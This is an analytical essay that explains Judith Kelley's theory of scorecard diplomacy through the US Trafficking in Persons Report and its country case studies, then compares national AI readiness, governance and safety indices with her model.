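# Judith Kelley's Scorecard Diplomacy as a Model for Rating AI Companies and Countries

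## What scorecard diplomacy is and how it is meant to work

Scorecard diplomacy is the attempt to change what governments do by publicly grading states on a regular schedule and backing the grades with diplomacy, practical assistance and third-party pressure. Judith Kelley, a political scientist at Duke University, named the practice and set out a theory of it in *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017). She argues that even grades backed by little money or force influence governments, because governments care how others judge them. Her earlier research had found that observing elections and reporting on them could improve them, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy.

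Kelley's main case is the Trafficking in Persons (TIP) Report, in which the US State Department grades governments every year on their response to human trafficking. She writes about states. Applying her theory to grades of AI companies, or to rankings of countries on AI, is an inference from it, and how well the theory fits them depends on the details of the mechanism.

### The report and its tiers

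Congress mandated the TIP Report in the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of October 2000, and the State Department published the first edition in 2001. Coverage had grown to 187 countries, including the United States, by the 2019 edition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report* (2019). The report uses four grades, with Tier 1 for governments that meet the Act's minimum standards. Governments that fall short are placed in Tier 2 if they are making significant efforts to meet the standards and in Tier 3 if they are not. The Tier 2 Watch List falls between these two grades and serves as a warning that a government may be moved to Tier 3.

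The State Department grades a government's efforts against trafficking over the past year, not the amount of trafficking in the country. The anti-slavery organisation IJM cautions that Tier 1 countries are "not necessarily free of trafficking". Nobody has a good count of victims. Kelley (2017), in *Human Trafficking*, cites a State Department estimate from 2002 of between 700,000 and 4 million. In 2014 the department reported that 44,000 victims had been identified over the past year and said the real number could be as high as 20 million.

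Kelley's own research is limited by the same gap in the data. In *Case studies* (2017), an online supplement to the book, she counts it as progress when a government moves towards the policies that US diplomats were pushing, and she leaves open whether those were the best policies. Her theory is therefore about how grades change government effort, and it can't show whether that effort then reduces trafficking.

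The US can also withhold some kinds of aid from Tier 3 governments, though the president can waive the restriction. In *Scorecard diplomacy*, a 2017 commentary for the Brookings Institution, Kelley described the possibility of sanctions as "so far, rather ignored".

### The five steps

Kelley describes scorecard diplomacy as a cycle of five steps. She calls the first two "Public Monitoring and Grading" and "Ongoing Diplomacy and Practical Assistance". The case studies trace the rest of the cycle through indirect pressure, concerns and outcomes.

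1. Public monitoring and grading: embassy staff collect information through the year, and the State Department publishes a tier for each country with a written account of its failings.
2. Ongoing diplomacy and practical assistance: diplomats meet ministers and officials to discuss what would raise the grade, and US grants pay for things like police training.
3. Indirect pressure: NGOs, intergovernmental organisations and journalists take up the grade and press the government with it, sometimes with US funding.
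4. Reputational concern: officials begin to worry about how citizens, peers and other governments see their performance.
5. Changed policy: the government passes a law, sets up an agency or prosecutes more traffickers, and the State Department grades the result in the next edition.

The steps overlap. A bad grade gets an ambassador a meeting with the minister, and the meeting adds to the worry the grade caused. The embassy's requests for data can also have an effect, because someone in the ministry has to collect the figures, and a unit that does this every year tends to become permanent. In Kelley's account, third parties improve the odds of success but aren't strictly necessary.

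### Ideals, behaviour and the gap between them

The book's second chapter, *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation*, models reputation as distances along a line. Let I be the behaviour the international community considers ideal, D the behaviour a domestic audience considers ideal, and B what the government actually does. A state's reputation abroad is how foreign audiences judge the performance gap |IB|, and its reputation at home is how citizens judge |BD|. In both cases, a smaller gap means a better reputation.

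Suppose I is 10 and B is 4. If D is also 10, people at home agree with the foreign criticism, and every reform improves the government's reputation both at home and abroad. If D is 6, reforms improve both reputations until B reaches 6, after which each further step helps the government's reputation abroad but hurts it at home. If D is 2, this conflict starts with the first reform. Kelley's example of such a conflict is Australia's policy of turning back refugees at sea, which was criticized abroad but broadly supported at home.

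None of the points is fixed. A rater that invokes a standard also helps to define it. The US, the rater in this case, joined Argentina in introducing the draft of the Palermo Protocol, the UN treaty against trafficking that the General Assembly adopted in November 2000. The treaty matters to the argument because a grade expresses little more than the rater's opinion unless the standard behind it is widely shared. Kelley writes that scorecard diplomacy "only works if it is grounded in a global normative or regulatory milieu", and by 2015 the protocol had 169 parties.

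Diplomacy can also shift D, by persuading local officials that trafficking is a real problem and theirs to solve. Moving D towards I widens |BD|, at least when D already lay between I and B, so the government now looks worse to its own people. Kelley writes that this move widens the gap between I and B, which is a small slip, since |IB| does not change under her own definitions.

### From gap to concern, and from concern to action

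A gap alone changes nothing, so Kelley adds three factors. Sensitivity and exposure produce concern, and prioritization determines whether that concern becomes policy.

Sensitivity is how much a bad reputation on the issue matters to the government. It is partly instrumental, because a government that wants aid, trade, tourists or a seat in an international body has more to lose. Mexico, for example, cared more about outside approval while it was negotiating the North American Free Trade Agreement. Sensitivity is also partly normative. It rises when the standard is well established, when the government has publicly signed up to it, and when the criticism comes from a group the government wants to belong to. A good general record can lower sensitivity. Norway can maintain its position on whaling because it has plenty of goodwill from other countries.

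Exposure is the amount of clear, credible public attention that the gap receives. A government can miss the standard without harming its reputation if nobody knows. NGOs, the press and sudden scandals raise exposure, while an inconsistent or unreliable rater lowers it. The rater's credibility also affects sensitivity, so the two factors are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

Prioritization covers everything that can stop a worried government from acting, such as a crowded agenda, political turmoil, a lack of trained staff, or officials who profit from the abuse. Kelley argues that because of these obstacles, trafficking is not an easy case, even though everybody condemns it. Victims are often foreigners who don't vote, enforcement is expensive, and in 2014 police and government officials were sources of trafficking in 68 countries. In Argentina, the interior minister told the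 local head of the International Organization for Migration (IOM) that a law covering adult victims would require the government to go after half of all provincial governors.

### Kazakhstan after its Tier 3 grade

Trafficking was not a big concern for Kazakhstan's government in the late 1990s, and in 1999 its National Commission on Women's and Family Issues declined to make it a priority. The U.S. Department of State (2001) noted that decision when it placed the country in Tier 3 in the first TIP Report, along with the lack of a specific law on trafficking and of assistance for victims. In the model's terms, B was far from I. The department also noted some steps taken before any grade existed, including a conference with the IOM in November 2000 and an inter-agency commission that still lacked a chair.

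Kazakhstan's officials were sensitive about their country's reputation for reasons that had little to do with trafficking. They wanted the world to see a modern country, and they hoped to chair the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body. The published grade exposed their record on trafficking. Larry Napper, the US ambassador from 2001 to 2004, recalled that senior officials reacted intensely. Kelley (2017) writes in *Kazakhstan* that the government at first thought cosmetic changes would be enough. In February 2002, just before the deadline for the next report, it amended the criminal code to cover the trafficking of adults. It also started training police and appointed an anti-trafficking coordinator. The U.S. Department of State (2002) cited the amendment and raised Kazakhstan to Tier 2, although Kelley describes implementation as "severely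 lacking".

Napper then went to Astana to explain to the minister of justice the kind of law the US wanted, and he discussed the legislation with members of parliament. The IOM and the OSCE, both with US funding, helped draft it. Kelley (2017), in *Case selection and methodology*, dates full criminalization to 2003. However, the government gave trafficking too little priority. Officials were complicit in it, and convictions fell from 13 in 2005 to one in 2006, after which the US put Kazakhstan on the Watch List. A Ministry of Justice official then asked the embassy exactly what would improve the grade, and the embassy supplied written recommendations. Kazakhstan had left the bottom grade within a year, but it has not reached the top one in more than two decades and is still in Tier 2 in the U.S. Department of State's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025).

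Kelley infers US influence from whether reform followed pressure, whether its content matched US recommendations, and whether the people involved said the pressure caused it. The evidence from Kazakhstan is strong on all three. But the embassy cables on trafficking in Kazakhstan that she could read begin only in 2005, so her account of the 2001 grade relies heavily on an ambassador's memory of his own work. Kazakhstan's bid for the 2009 OSCE chairmanship probably explains the later episodes better than the first.

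### What a grade adds to a critical report

A written report could include everything in a grade and add nuance, but Kelley thinks grades are useful largely because they leave that nuance out. A journalist can put a country's tier in a headline. Citizens who know nothing about trafficking policy can see that their country is in the same tier as a pariah state.

Grades also make countries easy to compare, and officials seem to feel these comparisons keenly. Kelley quotes a French official who asked, "You're telling me that France could easily be in Tier Two, with Nigeria?" Israel's deputy foreign minister complained in 2009 that the Americans had lumped Israel with Afghanistan, Jordan and Botswana.

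New grades come out every year, which gives officials a deadline and a chance at a better grade, and gives governments with good grades something to protect. When Ghana's minister for women and children heard in February 2005 that the country could lose its top grade if it did not pass a trafficking law, she replied, "we must keep Tier 1". Ghana had not received a bad grade. Kelley calls this kind of response anticipation. It makes her theory harder to test, because a government that reforms in time to avoid a downgrade does not appear among the downgraded.

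The drawback of this simplicity is that officials who want a particular tier may look for the easiest way to get it. Kelley concedes this in a 2017 article for the politics site Good Authority, naming Belarus as a government that tried to game the ratings instead of making real improvements.

### Reputation, shaming, sanctions and indicators

Scholars of international relations often use "reputation" to mean credibility, or whether others believe a state's threats and promises. In that sense, reputation should matter most in trade and security and least in human rights. Kelley uses the word more broadly, to mean how others judge a state's performance and character across many issues. A government that announces it will do nothing for trafficking victims, and keeps its word, is credible but has a terrible reputation in Kelley's sense. Her argument needs this broader sense because we can learn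 little from most countries' trafficking records about whether they would honour an alliance.

Kelley treats both cooperation after a bad grade and angry attempts to discredit the rater as signs of reputational concern, which leaves indifference as the main reaction that would count against her theory. She does offer a sharper test of whether governments care about more than aid. If they feared only losing aid, most of the reactions should come from governments with aid at risk, and officials with no aid at risk should not bother to compare their grade with a neighbour's.

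Scorecard diplomacy differs from sanctions, which work by imposing a cost. Kelley finds that poor tier ratings do not predict less investment, aid or trade, though the threat of sanctions still plays some part. After Thailand fell to Tier 3 in 2014, its business community worried about trade, especially in the fishing industry, and kept worrying after President Obama waived the sanctions. Kelley doubts that anyone can fully separate the fear of losing money from the shame of being under sanctions.

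One-off shaming has no follow-up, so a government can wait for a week of bad headlines to pass. It can't do that with a report that comes out every year with recommendations. Ratings of AI companies differ in the same way. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) distinguishes one-off analyses from indices that score the same companies regularly.

Most published ratings of states have no diplomats to follow up on them. A global performance indicator is a named, public set of ratings or rankings that compares the performance of states or other units. The idea builds on a definition by Davis, Kingsbury and Merry, which Infantino calls widely accepted and which begins with "a named collection of rank-ordered data". Kelley and Simmons's (2019) *Introduction* to a journal symposium on such indicators argues that they get their influence from framing issues,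 extending their creators' authority and, above all, recurrent comparison. By 2017, Kelley and Simmons had gathered data on more than 180 scorecards. An indicator can have effects without diplomacy, for instance when investors avoid a country that scores badly on ease of doing business. The TIP Report is an indicator backed by embassy staff, who can tell a minister what the grade means and help draft the law that would change it. Kelley expects schemes that come with practical assistance to work better than those that don't.

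## Whether US trafficking grades changed what governments did

If governments care about their trafficking grades, Kelley's theory implies that they will change their behaviour when the US first includes them in the TIP Report, gives them a harsh grade, or lowers their grade. They should also hurry reforms through before the next edition. Finally, governments that respond to a grade in words, whether with anger or promises, should be more likely to change their policies afterwards. This last prediction is the most central to the theory because it links policy change to visible concern about the grade.

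### New laws after inclusion and after bad grades

In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons tested the predictions about inclusion, harsh grades and downgrades by looking at when countries made trafficking a crime. They counted a law only if it covered both sex and labour trafficking, protected men, women and children, and set minimum sentences of three to five years. Fewer than 10% of countries had criminalized trafficking when the US began grading. The data cover 2000 to 2011, and 107 of the 160 countries in the largest sample passed such a law in that time.

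The two researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which countries without a law pass one. Countries in the report passed laws at 3.6 to 3.9 times the rate of countries left out of it, after accounting for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, laws in neighbouring countries and ratification of the Palermo Protocol. If a country left out of the report had a 3% chance of passing a law in a given year, a similar country in the report would have had a chance of roughly 11%.

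The rate also varied with the grade:

| Grade | Rate of passing a law, compared with countries not in the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Tier 2 Watch List | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The jump from Tier 2 to the Watch List is statistically significant, which fits the idea that governments react to falling below a visible threshold. The figure for Tier 1 is harder to explain because these governments had no bad grade to escape. Kelley and Simmons suggest that these governments wanted to keep their status, as Ghana did. Another possibility is that Tier 1 countries tend to have capable governments that would have passed a law anyway.

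In the model, a country's first downgrade to the Watch List or Tier 3 had no clear effect within a year, but the rate was about 1.7 times as high after two years and 2.1 times as high after three. Kazakhstan's rush to amend its criminal code within months of a bad grade was therefore not typical.

None of this evidence comes from an experiment, and Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their statistics can't establish causation. The US was also grading nearly every country by the end of the period, so the comparison with ungraded countries must rely mostly on data from the earlier years. The main results still held when Kelley and Simmons excluded the first four years of the report.

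### Deadlines, leaked cables and the NGO survey

Kelley addressed the other two predictions in her book. She reports in its *Introduction* that governments stepped up their efforts as the US reporting deadline approached, and that those with recorded reactions to their grades were more likely to criminalize trafficking.

Jamaica fits both patterns. After the US graded it Tier 3 in June 2005, the national security minister summoned US embassy officials to a 90-minute meeting with 15 senior Jamaican officials and demanded to know what would earn a passing grade. The US was due to reassess the grade that September, and the government made several reforms in between. Across countries, the bunching of laws before the deadline is harder to interpret, because parliaments have their own calendars and some of these laws might have passed in the same months without any report.

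Most of what Kelley knows about officials' reactions comes from US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released. About 8,500 of them, from 2001 to early 2010, mention human trafficking. The diplomats who wrote them didn't expect anyone outside the government to read them, so they contain things officials would not have said in public. In June 2008, for instance, a senior Omani official told the US ambassador that Oman might have to reassess its whole relationship with the US because of its grade. Omani officials also took notes in meetings about how to get a better grade, and Oman passed a full trafficking law the same year.

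The cables have two weaknesses as evidence. The diplomats who wrote them were also pressing for reform, so they had an interest in telling Washington that the pressure was working. A busy embassy also writes more cables and applies more pressure, so the link between recorded reactions and new laws may partly reflect how hard the US pushed, and not only how much the government worried about its reputation.

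Kelley checked the cables against other sources. Between 2012 and 2016, she and her assistants interviewed 90 people from governments, NGOs and intergovernmental organisations in 19 countries. Her team also invited 1,103 NGOs to take a survey in 2014. According to the *Global survey of anti-trafficking NGOs*, 480 (43.5%) replied, and they worked in 133 countries. Nearly 90% of respondents were based outside the US, and the questionnaire avoided drawing attention to the team's interest in US policy. *From the Trenches* (Heiss and Kelley 2016) found that these NGOs generally liked American work against trafficking. This helps check the diplomats' view of themselves, but some of the NGOs receive US money, and an NGO can approve of US efforts in a country whose government ignores those efforts.

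### Armenia and Zimbabwe

Kelley's 15 case studies show how the process worked in individual countries, but not how often it worked. She chose countries with plenty of diplomatic cables, which favoured places where the US was active, and she acknowledges that the sample over-represents improvement. Twelve of the 15 had fully criminalized trafficking by 2012. Comparing a country that responded with one that didn't is more instructive.

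The US first graded Armenia in 2002 and put it in Tier 3. The head of the government's migration department later said the grade had been "like a cold shower". An IOM official recalled that the organisation's earlier efforts had failed and that the government decided to work with it only after the US report. In October 2002 the prime minister set up a commission on trafficking. Armenia outlawed trafficking for sexual exploitation in April 2003 and strengthened the law in June 2006, following much of the US advice.

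Kelley's *Armenia* (2017) also found signs that officials were thinking about their country's standing. In 2007 the government compared its entry in the report with those of Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey to work out why its neighbours had better grades. Progress was uneven, though. In 2005 the minister of justice was still declaring that trafficking did not exist in Armenia as a phenomenon, and anti-trafficking work sped up only after a deputy prime minister took a personal interest. Armenia reached Tier 1 in 2013.

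Zimbabwe's government barely reacted to its grades. When the US put the country on the Watch List in 2004, embassy staff couldn't get meetings with officials to discuss it. In 2006 the US moved Zimbabwe to Tier 3, and the government dismissed the report as an American ploy to vilify the country. Parliament did not pass a trafficking law until March 2014, and that law fell short of the UN standard. Kelley (2017), in *Zimbabwe*, blames the government's bad relationship with the US, its lack of concern about human rights abuses, and the embassy's focus on more pressing disputes.

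Zimbabwean officials did care about some comparisons. South Africa pressed Zimbabwe to pass a trafficking law before the 2010 football World Cup, and Zimbabwe's attorney general began promoting one after learning, with surprise, that "even Mozambique" had introduced legislation. In a 2009 cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, embassy staff predicted that this regional pressure would probably work. This fits Kelley's view that peers matter and that a rater needs some standing with the government it grades. Denouncing a grade is a poor sign of concern on its own, since Oman and Zimbabwe both reacted angrily but only Oman passed a law soon afterwards.

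Other governments had too much else to deal with. Chad passed no anti-trafficking law despite considerable US engagement, which Kelley attributes to internal conflict and regional instability (*Chad*, 2017).

### Sanctions, trade and image

Kelley and Simmons found that inclusion in the report made countries more likely to pass anti-trafficking laws even if they received no US aid, while aid on its own had little effect. This suggests that governments were not just afraid of losing aid, and that reputation mattered too. Among countries in the report, aid may have made a law more likely, but the estimate was too uncertain to be confident. Countries that passed laws did not get extra aid afterwards.

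Differences in aid also do little to explain why Armenia reformed and Zimbabwe didn't. By Kelley's figures, the US gave Zimbabwe about $1.7 billion between 2001 and 2013 and Armenia about $1.4 billion. Aid from all donors averaged 5.1% of Zimbabwe's GDP and 6.6% of Armenia's. The comparison is rough, since only some kinds of aid were at risk and Zimbabwe was already under other sanctions. Money still mattered to some extent in Armenia. John Ordway, the US ambassador there from 2001 to 2004, told Kelley that both sides took the threat to assistance very seriously.

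Israel is better evidence that image matters. After the US put it in Tier 3 in 2001, a parliamentary committee called an urgent meeting, citing the threat of sanctions. But under the law at the time, sanctions were still two years away, and the president could waive them. Kelley (2017), in *Israel*, points out that officials kept trying to reach Tier 1 after the country had moved to Tier 2 and the threat had gone. Some told the political scientist Asif Efrat, who interviewed them for a 2012 book, that the report undermined Israel's search for international legitimacy. People may prefer to tell an interviewer that they acted out of concern for their country's good name, so the continued effort in Tier 2 is stronger evidence than what officials said.

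After Thailand dropped to Tier 3 in 2014, businesses there kept worrying even once the threat of sanctions had gone, so sanctions can't have been their only concern. They may have feared losing sales rather than cared about image for its own sake, because foreign buyers can drop a supplier without any order from Washington. Kelley counts fear of lost sales as one reason to care about reputation, so her theory fits Thailand whether the main motive was trade or pride. The worries of exporters are also only indirect evidence of why the government acted.

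### Whether the US graded the easy cases harshly

The US decides which governments to grade and how harshly. If it had given bad grades to governments that were about to pass laws anyway, the grades would look more effective than they were.

Before estimating any effects, Kelley and Simmons examined how countries came to be included in the US trafficking report and which ones received harsh grades. Until 2009, the US included a country only if it had reliable information about a significant trafficking problem, defined as more than 100 cases. In their data, inclusion depended mainly on how much information was available and how serious the problem was, and they found no sign that it depended on aid, trade or wealth. Harsh grades went more often to countries with less democracy, more corruption and a weaker rule of law, all of which should make reform harder. But these countries were also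 more likely to have ratified the Palermo Protocol, which made a law against trafficking more likely, so Kelley and Simmons adjusted for ratification.

They found little sign that the US lowered grades just before a law was due. Australia entered the report in Tier 1 in 2004 and stayed there until it fully criminalized trafficking in 2006, while Chile stayed in Tier 2 from 2004 until it passed its law in 2011. The main results also held when they excluded all EU countries, which were obliged at the European level to pass laws.

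Jordan is an exception. The US apparently moved it to the Watch List to speed up a law that officials had long been working on. Kelley counts speeding up a reform as influence, which seems fair, but some of the laws in the statistics would probably have passed a few years later without a bad grade.

### Laws, enforcement and trafficking itself

Kelley's main measure was whether countries criminalized trafficking, though passing a law is easier than enforcing it. She chose criminalization because it is fairly objective and because police need a specific offence to charge people with. She and Simmons also cite research suggesting that strict enforcement makes trafficking between countries less likely. But in the book's *Introduction* she calls the effect of the grades on the amount of trafficking "currently unknowable".

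Kelley's success stories look weaker when judged by enforcement. The US embassy pressed Armenia for years to prosecute officials complicit in trafficking, but in 2025 the U.S. Department of State wrote that the Armenian government had reported no investigations, prosecutions or convictions of such officials. Israel reached Tier 1 in 2012, but the US moved it back to Tier 2 in 2021 and described its prevention efforts as "woefully inadequate", as Spiro (2021) reported in *Israel downgraded in State Department human trafficking report*. The downgrade suggests that the US kept checking after it got the law it wanted, but also that two decades of grading had not produced lasting enforcement.

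The US government was slow to study this question. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Human Trafficking* that the State Department had not systematically assessed whether its trafficking report was effective. In 2019, the department gave the GAO a monitoring plan with yearly targets for measures such as the number of countries with inadequate laws. These figures can show whether governments are improving, but they can't by themselves show that the grades caused the improvement.

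### Politics and unexplained grades

Critics have long suspected that the US grades its friends too leniently and its opponents too harshly. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, described a process that could allow this. The office that prepares the report recommends a tier for each country, but other parts of the State Department have different priorities and can disagree. They usually resolve disagreements among themselves, but the secretary of state makes every final decision.

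In 2004, the US ambassador to Zimbabwe objected when he learned that the State Department planned to put the country in Tier 3. He said that the evidence was anecdotal and that the grade would damage American credibility on democracy. The department put Zimbabwe on the Watch List instead. The ambassador may have been right about the evidence, but he was also asking the department to weigh other foreign policy goals in a grade that was supposed to measure work against trafficking.

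Poor explanations make such suspicions harder to answer. The GAO examined 82 country entries from 2015 and 2016 in which the tier had changed, and found that most did not explicitly explain why. A minister who doesn't know why the grade fell also can't tell what would raise it. The department then improved its explanations, and all 48 entries for countries that changed tier in 2017 linked the change to specific evidence. The GAO has since closed all four of its recommendations as implemented.

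The US also grades itself. Advocates told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the country had hurt its credibility by giving itself the top grade while prosecutions and protection for foreign victims declined (*US criticised over top anti-trafficking ranking despite failings*).

Kelley agrees that the grades are imperfect and that governments sometimes have good reason to attack them, but she argues that they have worked anyway. The statistics from 2000 to 2011 support her, since critics considered the grades unscientific even though they appear to have prompted new laws. However, those statistics cover a period when the US had a well-staffed anti-trafficking office and published its report every summer.

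### Late reports and a smaller office

The State Department published the 2025 report in late September, nearly three months after it was due to go to Congress. The department had cut 71% of the staff in the office that writes the report. Lewis and Brunnstrom, in *U.S. puts Brazil, South Africa on human trafficking watch list* (2025), reported that a senior official defended the cuts by telling Congress that the people laid off had mainly been writing reports. Officials had answered journalists' questions about the report in previous years, but in 2025 the department made nobody available.

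The downgrades of Brazil and South Africa came during bitter disputes between those countries and President Trump, who had imposed tariffs on both. The report's stated reasons were that Brazil had started fewer investigations and prosecutions and that South Africa had identified fewer victims, although South Africa had convicted more traffickers. These may be good reasons for lower grades, but a government that wants to dismiss its grade as political can now easily make that case to its citizens. According to Kelley, a rater that loses credibility also loses influence.

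The next edition was even later. The U.S. Department of State's *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026) is dated 8 October, more than three months after the 30 June deadline. If governments hurry their reforms because they know when the next grade is coming, a delay of months makes those reforms easier to put off. A smaller office may also find it harder to explain grades and follow up on its recommendations, although embassies still do much of the work in each country.

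It is too early to tell whether governments have begun to take the grades less seriously. Fewer requests for advice on how to improve a grade, or fewer reforms after a downgrade, would be better evidence than public complaints about bias, because governments complained just as loudly in the years when they were passing laws. In Kelley and Simmons's data, the response to a first downgrade took two to three years to appear. If that holds, the effect of the 2025 downgrades would become visible only in 2027 or 2028.

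## National AI indices compared with Kelley's scorecards

Several organisations now rank countries on AI, but unlike the US State Department, they have no embassy staff to explain a bad result to a minister. The department's TIP Report grades governments on their efforts against human trafficking, while many AI indices rank countries by how much AI they have or how ready they are to use it. The reforms an AI index could encourage depend on what it treats as ideal.

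### Indices of capacity and readiness

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) ranks countries mainly on the strength of their AI research and industry. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes a version with 36 countries and 42 indicators in eight pillars. The indicators include journal publications, private investment and AI laws passed, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). Stanford's team set the default weights using its judgement, but users of Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* can change them. A government can therefore look for weights that improve its rank.

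Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues extended the tool's data to 2024 and streamlined its indicators for the November 2025 release (*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, 2025). Outlook Business reported in *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* that the US came first with 78.60 points, followed by China (36.95), India (21.59), South Korea (17.24) and the UK (16.64). India's score was little more than a quarter of the US score.

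The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes a broader measure, the Government AI Readiness Index, which assesses how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 governments on 69 indicators in six pillars. The US, France and the UK took the top three places. The pillars don't seem to be weighted equally, since the Netherlands ranks fourth and South Korea fifth even though South Korea's six pillar scores have a higher average (80.5, compared with 79.9). The International Monetary Fund's similar AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

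### Indices of governance, rights and safety

The Global Index on Responsible AI is closer to Kelley's scorecards, because it compares what governments do to protect people. Its second edition covers 135 countries and five areas linked to human rights, including labour, inclusion, and trust and safety. More countries are adopting AI strategies and laws, but many lack the means to enforce them, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The AI and Democratic Values Index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also rates national AI policies against human rights and democratic standards.

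Other indices mix governance with AI capacity. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, scored 40 countries on 43 indicators in four pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. High-income countries averaged 48 on AI development, while the other countries averaged 24. If the four pillars counted equally, high-income countries would lead by 10 points overall, and 6 of those points would come from the development pillar. A rich country may therefore rank high largely because of its AI industry. Countries also gain points for low exposure to AI risks and for public acceptance of AI, neither of which shows that the government has made AI safer.

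China ranked first in the AGILE Index and the US second, the reverse of the previous edition. Zeng and colleagues attribute the US drop mainly to looser policy on AI legislation, including the repeal of Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. A governance scorecard should lower a country's rank when its government relaxes its rules, as this one did. But Chinese institutes produced the index with Chinese public money, so American officials could dismiss the result as easily as Zimbabwe's government dismissed its trafficking grade.

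The same framework produced the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which compares 40 countries on their readiness for AI safety, including their preparation for existential risks. The US, the UK and China ranked highest, according to Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally AI safety*. Nine countries had both national laws related to AI safety and technical frameworks, but most such laws dealt with cybersecurity and information security. A high rank doesn't show that a government could stop the release of a dangerous model.

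The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) looks more closely at that kind of ability. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for risks from the most capable AI, and some of its writers also worked on the AGILE Index. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and only about a fifth for limiting risks when AI systems are deployed.

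The World Internet Conference lists countries alphabetically within income groups and warns readers not to treat the assessment as a ranking. The caution is reasonable for a study based on public information, but in Kelley's theory it removes much of the pressure on governments, because officials respond to seeing their country below a neighbour.

### India's place on different measures

India is third in Stanford's ranking and 27th in Oxford's. The table shows the Oxford index's pillar scores for India, Denmark and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

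| Pillar | Denmark (11th) | UAE (19th) | India (27th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 92.50 | 73.00 | 96.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 59.51 | 73.77 | 63.31 |
| Governance | 94.02 | 72.50 | 64.03 |
| Public sector adoption | 85.26 | 97.27 | 79.07 |
| Development and diffusion | 58.91 | 57.34 | 54.85 |
| Resilience | 90.01 | 43.15 | 59.46 |

Only four countries rank above India on policy capacity, which covers a government's vision for AI, the resources behind it and its international cooperation. But more than 70 countries, including Kenya and Rwanda, rank above India on governance, which covers principles that protect people's rights and the structures for applying them.

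Zeng and colleagues also place India in their weakest group, the "Foundation Seekers", with relatively low scores on all four AGILE pillars. One of those pillars is AI development, so the AGILE and Stanford indices rate India's capacity differently, in addition to measuring different things. The Oxford pillars allow a fairer comparison because one team scored them all in the same year.

An Indian minister who wanted to keep third place in Stanford's ranking would have reason to fund research and attract private investment. The same minister could raise the Oxford governance score by publishing clear principles on rights and making government departments follow them. The World Internet Conference found gaps across countries that suggest a third set of reforms, such as a system for reporting AI incidents and controls on what AI agents may do. These reforms most resemble what US diplomats asked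 of governments on trafficking, because they target a harm directly.

### Whether capacity rankings encourage racing

A country can rise in a ranking only if another falls. If the scores depend on investment and research, a government that wants to climb has a reason to build AI faster, and its rivals then have a reason to respond. Trafficking grades don't create this contest, since in principle every government could reach Tier 1.

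Defenders of readiness indices can reply that these scores also reward regulation and skills, and the Oxford figures partly support them. Denmark ranks eight places above the UAE, despite weaker infrastructure and less use of AI in the public sector, because it scores much higher on policy capacity, governance and resilience. A government could therefore improve its rank by writing better rules.

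Strength in one pillar can make up for weakness in another. The UAE is in the top 20 despite scoring 43.15 on resilience, a pillar that includes preparing for new risks to national safety and security. By contrast, a government that falls short of the minimum standards on trafficking is not supposed to get Tier 1, however well it does elsewhere. Stanford's 2024 version had pillars for responsible AI and for policy and governance, but counting the AI laws a country has passed can't show whether those laws restrain anyone.

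It is also hard to show that rankings have pushed any government into an AI race. Iida and colleagues describe a July 2025 US order that promoted exports of American AI technology to secure continued dominance. The US was already first in their index and had many other reasons to compete. Rankings may add to the rivalry, but they are unlikely to be its main cause.

### How governments react

Governments like to publicize good results. Kazakhstan's AI ministry highlighted its 60th place in the Oxford index, up from 76th (The Diplomatic Insight, *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*). The Saudi Press Agency announced that Saudi Arabia had come first in its region (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025)). Safety rankings can attract favourable publicity too, as Economy Middle East's coverage of Saudi Arabia's 11th place on the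 safety index shows.

Some governments turn rankings into goals. Türkiye's national AI strategy for 2021 to 2025 set a goal of ranking among the top 20 countries in international AI indices, but Türkiye ranked 53rd in the 2025 Oxford index. Governments also dispute results. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, rejected the IMF's placement of India in a second group of AI powers and cited Stanford's ranking instead. Because there are so many AI indices, a government can often answer a poor result by citing a better one, whereas a government with a bad trafficking grade has no rival report of similar standing to cite.

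Oxford Insights published incorrect scores and ranks for its government AI readiness index in December 2025 and replaced them in January 2026. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported the original ranks. The correction moved the Philippines from 49th to 43rd, China from sixth to eighth, and South Korea from eighth to fifth. Kazakhstan is 58th in the corrected table. The index had previously measured only how ready governments were to use AI in public services, but Oxford Insights broadened it in 2025, so Kazakhstan's climb may be due as much to the new method as to anything its government did.

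Revisions affect Stanford's ranking too. Campus Technology reported that Stanford ranked India fourth on 2023 data, but the 2025 release ranked India seventh for the same year. India's celebrated jump from seventh to third is a rise of only one place from the rank Stanford first published. Kelley's mechanism depends on repeated comparison, which loses much of its value when a minister can't tell whether a higher rank reflects a reform or a revision to the index.

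Boasts and complaints show that governments care about these rankings, but they aren't changes in policy. Türkiye's target comes closer to one, but it doesn't show that officials changed any particular programme to meet it. Evidence like Kelley's would have to link a country's ranking to a specific reform.

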